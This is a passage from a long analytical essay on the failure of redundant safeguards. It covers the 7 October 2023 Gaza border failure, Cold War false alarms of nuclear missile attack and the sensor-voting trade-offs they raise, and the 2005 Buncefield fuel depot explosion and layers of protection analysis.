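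These times come partly from the inquiry into the army's operations staff, which Turgeman's panel also graded red. The times are probably more reliable than the inquiry's conclusions, because the command centre records everything that happens there. The count of breaches has changed as investigators did more work. Early reports gave about 30, the inquiries published in February 2025 gave 114, and JNS's *7,000 Gazans took part in Oct. 7 attacks, new IDF data shows* gives an estimate of 119.

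### The case against the technology

One explanation is that Israel trusted machines too much. Officers who make this argument usually point to the barrier's effect on the people behind it. Sabag, a former chief engineering officer who investigated the failure, told N12 that a long and expensive project of this kind "creates excessive confidence". He compared the barrier with the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications of the 1930s, and with the Bar-Lev Line, the Israeli forts on the Suez Canal that Egypt overran in 1973.

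Within days of the attack, four senior security officials told The New York Times that reliance on the barrier had led the army to think it did not need large numbers of troops on the border, The Times of Israel reported. The army's own findings list dependence on the barrier together with the reduction in troops, according to Fox News. Lappin's *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’* quotes Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, who blames technological dependence for the decline of old routines such as the dawn alert, when every soldier at a post gets up before first light and prepares to defend it. At Nahal Oz on 7 October, only the command posts, standby platoons and patrols were supposed to carry out the dawn alert, and one small unit slept through it.

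Few people seem to have tested the barrier as an enemy would. Langotsky, a former adviser on tunnel warfare, told N12 that he had proposed an exercise in which someone played Hamas and looked for ways through, and that he did not think the army ever held one. N12 also reported that Hamas tried out motorcycles, small bridges and explosives on the fence in the weeks before the attack, and that a week beforehand it blew up a structural beam without provoking a response.

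Israel's Defence Ministry rejects the criticism of the barrier. It says that the underground part disrupted more than 30 tunnels and prevented new ones, and that the sensors provided early warning and real-time information. It also says that the fence met its operational requirements, which were to stop infiltration and did not include withstanding a mass breach with explosives. The reports from Nahal Oz support the claim about the sensors, at least for the first minutes. Hamas's decision to attack over land also suggests that the underground wall worked.

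If the ministry is right about the requirements, the builders delivered what the army had ordered, and the coverage gap came from the army's own requirements. This does not fit well with what officials had told the public. Brigadier-General Eran Ophir, who led the project, had said the fence would respond to all the threats in the area. People who lived nearby believed such assurances, and apparently many of the soldiers did too.

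### The case that Israel dismissed its warnings

Larry Hanauer and Michael Connell of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, argue in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024) that Israel had ample warning and that its leaders refused to believe it. They also find gaps in collection, such as a 2021 decision to reduce Unit 8200's coverage of Gaza, but think that better use of the information Israel already had would probably have prevented the conflict or greatly limited it.

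Their main evidence is a 40-page Hamas plan that the army code-named "Jericho Wall". In May 2022 analysts briefed the heads of military intelligence and Southern Command on it. In July the Gaza Division's intelligence officer called it the gravest threat the army had to defend against. The plan described drones disabling the cameras and communications, followed by a raid from many directions on a Jewish holiday or Sabbath. Senior officers thought Hamas could not carry it out. The army continued to keep only half the garrison at Nahal Oz at weekends, a policy that investigators say was based on the assumption that attacks would come on weekdays.

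Junior soldiers repeatedly connected the Jericho Wall plan with what they saw. Observers reported that Nukhba fighters were training near the fence almost daily, practising attacks on a model tank and replicas of Israeli villages, and seemed to know where the cameras were. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that Hamas battalions were drilling twice a week and called this "preparation for the real thing". A lieutenant-colonel replied that it sounded imaginary to him. Halevi, who had earlier headed military intelligence and Southern Command, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the war began, according to Ynetnews.

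Hanauer and Connell worked largely from press reports, before the army had published its inquiries. Turgeman's panel, with access to the army's material and 80 interviews, reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. It found that the attack did not result from a lack of information, and that the intelligence could and should have led to an alert. Israel National News lists the panel's six causes, which include a failure to engage with Jericho Wall, a lasting gap between the threats the army defined and its preparations for them, and poor decisions on the night. The list does not include the barrier as a separate cause.

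Hindsight makes this case look stronger than it would have looked at the time. Investigators start from an attack and look back for reports that fit it, while an officer in 2023 also had reassuring reports and a history of Hamas exercises that led to nothing. The intelligence was also less complete than the phrase "warnings ignored" suggests. Investigators found that Unit 8200 supplied no locations for the attackers' phones and radios, even while thousands of them were operating inside Israel. A former commander of the unit told Lappin, in *‘There was no focal point on Oct. 7'*, that the lack of a central alert mechanism was a critical factor. On his account, the information existed but no one was responsible for putting it together.

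Dismissed warnings are nevertheless the better supported of the two explanations, at least for the night itself. Unlocking the machine guns, manning the towers and putting the tank crews on standby would have helped at Nahal Oz and taken little effort or time. The army had between six and nine hours to do this after the signs appeared. An alert would not necessarily have stopped the invasion, and the army's investigators claim only that it might have disrupted it.

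Trust in technology more plausibly explains why the garrison was thin than why commanders decided not to wake the troops. The garrison was also thin because the army had moved forces to the West Bank, where ministers saw a greater danger, and because of a weekend leave policy that had nothing to do with the fence. The two explanations also overlap. Jericho Wall described how to disable the barrier's surveillance, so anyone who took the plan seriously could have used it to test the cameras and the control system. Senior officers dismissed it as unrealistic, and so missed both the warning and the chance to review the barrier's design.

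### Evidence that could decide between them

Monthly records of troop numbers on the Gaza border from 2018 to 2023 would be a good first source of evidence. If numbers fell when the barrier was completed, and commanders cited the barrier in their orders as the reason, that would strongly support the explanation that the army relied on technology in place of troops. If numbers fell only when units left for the West Bank, the more likely cause would be that the army ranked Gaza as the lesser threat.

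The written reasons for rejecting Jericho Wall in 2022 matter even more, because they could show whether officers were relying on technology and thought the fence would make the plan impossible. If they instead thought Hamas lacked the will or the skill, they would have rejected the plan even without a fence.

A third test would compare bases that kept their view of the border with bases that lost it. Equipment logs should show which cameras, towers and radio links still worked at each minute of the morning. If both groups fared about as badly, the loss of the sensors made little difference and the shortage of ready troops was decisive. The evidence from Nahal Oz supports this explanation, but it is only one base and was unusually badly guarded.

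Officers dismissed the activation of Israeli SIM cards in October because no attack had followed earlier activations. Investigators could compare the dates of all those earlier activations with the dates of the three near-invasions that Israel missed. If some coincided with attacks that Hamas prepared and then postponed, they were true alarms, and the army had learned from them to ignore the signal.

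The government holds much of this material, and no inquiry has yet had access to all of it. *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* (Benson, 2026) notes that the army examined the operations staff without the cooperation of Shin Bet or the police, and that its inquiries did not cover decisions by political leaders. After Turgeman reported, the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate how the army had handled Jericho Wall. Material presented to Numa's panel, as described in Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, limits the argument that the army had been warned. If Hamas had attacked in April 2022, the army would not have known the plan's full scope, because it obtained the detailed version about a month later.

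The State Comptroller of Israel (2025), who audits the government, found that the country had no formal national security concept to guide the army's priorities. In a June 2026 report on the evacuation of the wounded, he attributed the failures to the army's inability to defend the border communities (Israel National News' *State Comptroller*). That same week the High Court ruled against his handling of his 7 October reports, according to Arutz Sheva's *חקירת מחדלי ה-7 באוקטובר* (2026). Kikar HaShabbat's *המבקר מאשים* reports that the court halted eight of his audits of the attack and the war.

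A state commission of inquiry, the kind of body that investigated the 1973 war, could summon witnesses from the army, Shin Bet and the cabinet. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu refused to set one up, arguing that it would be politically biased. His coalition preferred a commission whose members politicians would choose. Its bill to create one passed a first reading by 59 votes to none on 6 July 2026, while the opposition boycotted the vote (The Straits Times, *Israel Parliament advances Bill for inquiry into Oct 7 failures*). His opponents won a parliamentary majority in the autumn election. On 25 November the Knesset, Israel's parliament, gave preliminary approval by 65 votes to 50 to a five-member state commission, which would examine events from the end of the 2014 war to January 2026 (Karmel, *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*). The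 bill needs three more readings, and the commission would have a year after it is set up to publish an interim report.

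## False alarms of missile attack, and the use of two kinds of sensor

In 1973 and 2023 Israel failed to prepare for real attacks. People who watch for nuclear missiles have to avoid that mistake and also the opposite one, because a government that believes a false alarm may fire its own missiles at a country that has not attacked. They have little time to check a warning, since a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. The danger is greatest under *launch-on-warning*, which Borning (1987) describes as a policy of firing missiles on a warning that an attack is imminent.

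Missile-warning equipment has produced false alarms since it was first used. In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Officers quickly recognised the mistake. Four later alarms took longer to resolve, and each had a different cause.

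### 1961: separate lines through one relay station

The Greenland radar at Thule was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* says the planners wanted it to alert commanders at least 15 minutes before impact. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers, thought a Soviet attack might begin by destroying Thule, so it treated a loss of contact as a possible sign of war. SAC relied on several telephone and telegraph routes, including commercial circuits, so that one broken cable would not look like an attack.

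In November 1961 all the routes went dead at once. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper article on what appears to be the same event, reports that officers at SAC saw signals on a display board, told their commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs. Those lines were dead too. Either an attack was under way or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its peak, but intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations for a strike. SAC alerted all its bases in the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines, with orders not to take off.

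The second source was another B-52, already in the air near Thule. Its crew radioed the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. The lines came back after just over four minutes, according to the newspaper. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, says every route between the two headquarters ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The extra routes therefore could not protect SAC against a failure at that station.

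### Two physical effects

In the 1970s the United States added satellites that detect the infrared light of a burning missile motor. Ground radars then track the missile as a solid object. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, describes this "dual phenomenology" as a fundamental design feature of the warning system. Other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can look like a missile motor in infrared, and falling space debris can look like a missile on radar, but few things look like a missile on both kinds of sensor.

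The readings went to four command posts: the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; SAC's headquarters in Nebraska; the Pentagon; and an alternate post in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent out the results.

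When a reading looked suspicious, duty officers held a missile display conference by telephone. If the NORAD commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Duty officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

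An ageing radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon caused two of the four false alarms. In October 1979 it picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit, and in March 1980 it picked up a Soviet training launch that seemed to be heading towards the United States. The other two alarms came from NORAD's computers while the sensors were working normally.

### 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The computers automatically sent the same warning to the other command posts. The warning came from a simulation. The U.S. Space Force says engineers had scheduled a test of new warning software on an off-line backup system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the better-known version, in which a technician loaded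 a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that story a distortion. The simulated attack somehow passed from the test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) sent the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, a memorandum for President Carter in which the defence secretary, Harold Brown, described the response. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies, because they could compare NORAD's warning with data that reached them directly. The satellites were working and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Officers conclusively determined in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

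Other accounts give different times. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to conclude there was no attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says that officials needed only three minutes to discover and correct the error. These times may refer to different events, such as the end of the false display and the formal assessment.

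Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. He wrote his memorandum that same month, but he was defending a system for which he was responsible.

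The most famous detail, a night-time call to Brzezinski, is even less certain. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, heard the story from Brzezinski. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200, and cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski was to call the president. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) dates a similar call, from the Pentagon to Odom, to 3 October, when the Oregon radar gave its false reading. The people recalling these events may have confused the two alarms.

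### 1980: a chip that changed the numbers

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a device that assembled the messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, a fault that investigators blamed on a 46-cent chip.

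The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the timeline. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. Early on 3 June it showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's staff, whom SAC telephoned, saw nothing wrong because their screens received data by a different route. They had no display showing the data they sent to everyone else.

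Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Twelve minutes after the first false display, 200 missiles appeared on screens at the Pentagon, and the duty officer called a display conference. He then raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a missile launched from the Soviet Union would already have landed.

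The false numbers returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. Engineers had changed the software after the first alarm to catch any repeat of the error, but the change did not work.

### 1983: reflected sunlight

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, by most accounts within about five minutes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile flames.

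In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, but in the first minutes this was weak evidence, because the missiles would still have been below their horizon. Petrov therefore made his decision before a second kind of sensor could properly confirm or refute the first. Much of this account depends on his memory.

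Petrov's reasoning resembles the Conception of 1973, in which an officer also dismissed a warning because it did not fit his idea of how the enemy would attack. This time the idea was right, but if the United States had planned to begin an attack with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command centres, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real one.

### The cost in time

Requiring detection by two kinds of sensor uses up warning time. According to the National Security Archive, American satellites give 25 to 30 minutes' warning before impact, and the BMEWS radars give about 15. Waiting for the radars therefore takes 10 to 15 minutes, or 40 to 50 per cent of the time available. The remaining time must cover the conferences, the call to the president, a decision that Brzezinski expected to take three to seven minutes, and sending the orders.

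Missiles launched from submarines near the coast leave much less warning time. One American radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of them. After the false alarm of October 1979, Odom told Brzezinski that the experience had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Hart and Goldwater add that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the system might work fully for only a short time after the first detection. Soviet radars and satellites gave 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack from the United States, but the American Pershing II missiles about to arrive in Europe could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

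### Voting among sensors

The choice between trusting one sensor and waiting for two also affects how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each sensor misses 2 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no attack, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

These figures assume that the sensors err independently, and that each misses 2 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of quiet occasions. If commanders act only when both of two sensors agree, they miss 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 per cent of attacks, and the false-alarm rate is 0.05² = 0.25 per cent. If they act on an alarm from either sensor, the miss rate falls to 0.02² = 0.04 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent. With three sensors, if at least two must agree, the miss rate is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12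 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73 per cent.

| Rule for acting | Real attacks missed | False alarms when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 2 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Both of two sensors | 3.96 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| Either of two sensors | 0.04 per cent | 9.75 per cent |
| Any two of three sensors | about 0.12 per cent | about 0.73 per cent |

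Of these voting rules, only two out of three improves on a single sensor in both columns, but it needs a third sensor that fails for different reasons from the other two, which is hard to find. If 10 per cent of each sensor's false alarms had a shared cause, the false-alarm rate for two sensors that must agree would rise from 0.25 to about 0.70 per cent, according to the beta-factor formula.

In the false alarm of 1979, satellite detections and radar tracks on a NORAD screen could both have come from the same test program, because a simulated attack can include both. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could catch the error because some of their sensor data bypassed NORAD's computers.

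Even when two independent sensors both raise an alarm, it can be more likely false than real, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack is under way 1 in every 10,000 times that officers check the sensors. With the rates above, an alarm from one sensor is real about 1 time in 500, and an alarm from both about 1 time in 27. Officers were therefore right to consider the political situation as well. Low tension in November 1979 made them sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The same readings would have been more alarming in a crisis.

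One way to handle the trade-off is to require more evidence for some actions than for others. In June 1980 SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, because crews could switch the engines off again and bombers on the ground would not survive a real strike. Launching nuclear weapons required much more evidence and the president's order. Hart and Goldwater defend the early alerts as prudent. But the other side may notice such preparations and respond with its own. When journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American false alarm could set off such a chain reaction, one official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

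### The bombers over Thule

The B-52 was near Thule in November 1961 because SAC had begun that year to keep a bomber circling within sight of the radar station, so that its crew could tell headquarters whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken line. The bombers carried nuclear weapons because they were also part of SAC's airborne alert, a force that stayed in the air ready to strike.

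On 21 January 1968 a bomber caught fire when hot engine air ignited rubber cushions that were blocking a heating vent, according to PS Audio's *Command and Control*. The plane lost all power and the crew bailed out, but one of them died. The bomber hit the sea ice seven miles west of Thule with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives exploded and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

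Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that backups can create new dangers, and uses the Thule crash as an example. If one of the bombs had exploded near the base, SAC would have lost contact with both the radar station and the bomber, and sensors at Thule would have reported a nuclear explosion. These three signs would have seemed to be separate evidence of a Soviet attack, but all of them would have come from the plane that SAC had sent to prevent a false alarm. In a 2004 article, Sagan added that redundancy can also backfire when people become less careful because they expect a colleague to catch a problem, or when an organisation takes greater risks because it feels safer.

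Sagan also criticizes how officials interpreted the alarms of 1979 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive, he argues that a false alarm could have ended much worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. He thinks officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoided looking at how they had designed the command system.

Defenders of the system point out that its safeguards worked. Brown told Carter that the redundant warning paths had made correct decisions possible in 1979 and eliminated the risk of hasty action. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people correctly judged the false data. An opinion article in Warrior Maven agrees and calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, noting that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. PBS examined four false alarms in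 American, Soviet and Russian warning systems and found that in three of them officers decided not to respond after satellites showed no sign of a massive attack.

The defenders have the better case on what happened in 1979 and 1980. Within minutes, independent sensor data showed that both alarms were false, and the president never had to make a decision. But the record is too short to prove that the system is safe. If each of the four alarms in this section had carried a 1 in 10 chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all four without a war would still have been 66 per cent. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

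Sagan's example is an argument against only some backups. The Thule mission was dangerous because the plane that checked for false alarms also carried hydrogen bombs. An unarmed plane could have done the same job. SAC stopped flying routine missions with nuclear weapons after the crash. A satellite that detects missile launches adds another source of false alarms, as the Soviet Union found in 1983, but it cannot itself cause a nuclear explosion at the site it monitors.

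### Repairs after 1980 and the systems since

NORAD stopped testing its lines with messages in the format of an attack warning, so a stray digit could no longer turn a test message into a report of missiles. New software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and a new display showed NORAD's staff what the other command posts were receiving. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

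These changes did not depend on finding the exact fault, which helped because the diagnosis was not completely certain. Several laboratories examined the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins, and the contractor Ford Aerospace concluded from its analysis that the chip itself was at fault. But Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

NORAD built a separate computer centre in Colorado Springs to keep test data off the live screens, and it began operating in September 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, puts the centre's cost at 16 million dollars and concludes that an alarm like the one in 1979 should not happen again. The auditors also found that the computers in Cheyenne Mountain still lacked an uninterruptible power supply, so a power failure could disable several of them at once. Another fix required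 NORAD's commander to release every outgoing warning. This makes it harder for a faulty message to get out, but waiting for one person could also delay a real warning.

GAO testified in 1985 that false events were continuing after the repairs, that the command posts' computers still did not process data identically, and that modern replacements would not be ready before 1992. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. He also thought that the option of launching while under attack, which entered American war plans in the late 1970s, had weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

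In January 1995, Russian radars detected a weather rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like the first stage of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. The Arms Control Association wrote in about 2019 that the United States and Russia each still had hundreds of warheads they could fire within minutes of an order, and that both presidents could still choose to retaliate before confirming an attack.

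The United States has upgraded its ground radars and, since 2011, has been launching newer infrared satellites into high orbits over the equator. Russia's Soviet-designed warning satellites had all stopped working by early 2015, and the first replacement did not reach orbit until that November. Until then, Russia had radars but no satellites to check them against. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged one of Russia's early-warning radars, at Armavir in the south of the country. Both countries keep secret how much of their networks is working on a given day.

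## Buncefield 2005: two level instruments on one petrol tank

The Buncefield fuel depot at Hemel Hempstead in Hertfordshire was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom in 2005. Early on Sunday 11 December that year, petrol overflowed from one of its tanks and the vapour exploded. Like the American missile-warning system, the tank had two sensors that worked on different principles, a gauge that followed the level continuously and a switch near the top. Neither raised an alarm, because the gauge had stuck and the switch could not respond to the rising petrol.

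The tank belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, a joint venture between the oil companies Total and Chevron. It had a board of directors but no employees, and Total's staff ran the site. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety in Britain, and the Environment Agency investigated the explosion for more than four years. Together they form the Competent Authority for sites with major hazards. They could not publish the underlying causes until the criminal trial ended, and did so in the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011).

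### The night of 10 December

At 6.50 on Saturday evening, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3.05 a.m. the level on the control-room screen stopped rising, although the petrol kept coming. The tank overflowed at 5.37, so the control room had two and a half hours to discover the fault. An early account, Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), gives the flow as 550 cubic metres an hour and estimates that the tank should have been full by 5.20. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, went in between the time the gauge stuck and the overflow.

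Petrol spilled from vents in the tank roof, and a white cloud, probably of vapour and ice crystals, spread through the still air until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firefighting water pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, and the most likely source of ignition is a spark from that pump.

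More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet on a Sunday morning. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

The tanks stood inside bunds, walled enclosures that hold spilled liquid. These failed too, because several had joints without fire-resistant seals. The heat of the fire opened the joints when the bunds were most needed, and fuel and firefighting foam leaked out. Pollutants reached the chalk below the site, from which the region draws drinking water, but did not affect supplies.

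### Three alarms on one gauge

The gauge was part of an automatic tank gauging system with three alarms for a rising level. Supervisors set the first themselves, as a reminder to act. The second, the "high" alarm, was set below the tank's maximum working level, and the third, the "high-high" alarm, was a little below the independent switch.

The system triggered all three alarms by comparing the same gauge reading with three thresholds, so when the reading froze below the lowest threshold, no alarm could sound. The three alarms were therefore a single layer of protection against a stuck gauge, and a fourth threshold would not have helped. They were more useful against human error, since a supervisor who overlooked the first alarm might respond to the second.

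An attentive supervisor could have noticed that the level had stopped moving during a delivery. But the control room had only one screen for the tank gauges, and it could show the full status of only one tank at a time. That night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows for other tanks. The supervisors also relied on the alarms to know when to act. In a later civil case, Mr Justice David Steel accepted as legitimate the suggestion that nobody had been monitoring the screens and that the supervisors were simply waiting for an alarm.

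The eight supervisors each used the alarms differently. When storage space was short, some let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally the "high-high" alarm. The supervisors had no detailed written procedure for filling a tank.

Stopping the petrol would also have been awkward. The screen had a red emergency-stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves, and some supervisors did not know this. Apart from the independent switch, the only ways to shut off the pipeline filling Tank 912 were to telephone another terminal or have someone use a call point on a neighbouring company's site.

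The supervisors also could not see the pipeline's flow rate. Shortly before the explosion, it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. At the higher rate, a margin at the top of the tank that had allowed five minutes to respond would have allowed about three.

Later versions of the gauging system could compare the measured level with the filling data and raise an alarm if the two disagreed. This check does not require a second gauge inside the tank. It could have alerted the supervisors soon after 3.05, but the site had not upgraded its system.

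### The switch and its padlock

The independent switch was the last protection against an overflow. It was meant to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Tank 912 had a lid that floated on the petrol. If the level rose too far, the lid would lift a weight that hung from the switch, the weight would raise a magnet, and the magnet would operate an electrical contact.

TAV Engineering, which made the switch, had fitted it with a lever so that people could test it without overfilling the tank. When the lever was horizontal, the switch worked normally. Raising the lever lifted the magnet and set off the alarm, just as the floating lid would have done. Lowering it disabled the switch. The lowered position had no use on Tank 912. It existed because other customers used the device to detect a low level, and they tested it by lowering the lever.

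Only a padlock held the lever horizontal. If the tester did not put the padlock back, the lever could stay in the lower position or drop there by itself. Nobody had fitted a padlock to the switch on Tank 912.

The routine test could not reveal this fault because it began with raising the lever, which temporarily corrected the fault. The tester then heard the alarm and recorded a pass. If the lever fell afterwards, the switch was disabled until the next test.

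The padlock had mattered less on an earlier TAV design, in which the lever rested in a notch. TAV changed the design in 1996 without making the padlock's new role clear to customers. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, thought the padlock was meant to stop tampering and left it off. Total's staff did not know they needed one.

The Competent Authority found fault with all three companies. TAV knew that its switches went to hazardous sites, but did not ask what this one was for. Motherwell did not get the information it needed to install a safety device. The site's safety report required a formal review when critical equipment changed, but nobody carried one out for the new switch. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, which protects the switch even if the installer and the tester do not know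 what the padlock is for.

### Faults that people tolerated

The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between 31 August 2005, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and 11 December. The supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top of the tank and letting it settle again, which they called "stowing". At other times they called in Motherwell, whose engineers got the gauge moving but never found out why it stuck.

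Supervisors noted only some of these failures, and nobody entered any of them in the site's electronic defect log. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge had failed. Since each quick repair restored the reading, nobody had an immediate reason to replace the instrument.

The site had also become used to working without the switch. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the old switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept the tank in use for the three months until the replacement arrived. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had gone without a working switch for at least nine months. The unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other, but the managers never considered the two weaknesses together.

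The supervisors had little time to spare. The amount of fuel passing through the terminal had quadrupled since the late 1960s, partly because the terminal had taken over the work of a neighbouring Shell terminal in 2002. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts without fixed breaks, sometimes 84 hours in a week. They had about 15 unpaid minutes to hand over to the next shift, using a form that covered only one of the three pipelines. On the night of the overflow, they seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

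Some supervisors had noticed that the gauging system was unreliable. They kept an alarm clock in the control room and occasionally used it to remind themselves when a tank was nearly full. One supervisor asked for a back-up switch because the system was deteriorating. Shortly before the explosion, the operations manager offered to resign because of the pressure of the job.

A shortage of money only partly explains these failings. The supervisors resisted hiring another colleague because they would have lost overtime pay. Mr Justice Calvert-Smith, who sentenced the companies, attributed the failings more to slackness, inefficiency and complacency than to cost-cutting. The regulators focused most on the managers, who had brought in auditors to check that safety systems existed but had not found out whether anyone used them.

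### Layers of protection analysis

After the explosion, a task group of regulators and companies asked how reliable the overfill protection at such depots needed to be. It recommended *layers of protection analysis*, usually abbreviated to LOPA. An analyst lists the events that could start an accident, estimates how often each occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that every protection against it fails. The chance that a protection does not work at the moment it is needed is its *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD. For one initiating event with two protections:

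frequency of accident = frequency of initiating event × PFD of first layer × PFD of second layer

The analyst adds up the results for all the initiating events and compares the total with a target. Some analysts also multiply each result by the chance that the vapour ignites or that somebody is close enough to be hurt. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities together is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event.

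In a hypothetical example, a company fills a tank 20 times a year. On 1 fill in 100, the supervisor misjudges the remaining space and lets the transfer run too long, so the initiating frequency is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year. The company will accept one fatal explosion at this tank in a million years, and it thinks 1 overflow in 100 would kill someone. It can therefore accept one overflow in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year.

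The tank has three alarms on one gauge, each with a PFD of 0.1, and an independent switch with a PFD of 0.01. An analyst who treats them as four independent layers calculates 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000002 overflows a year, which is 50 times lower than the target.

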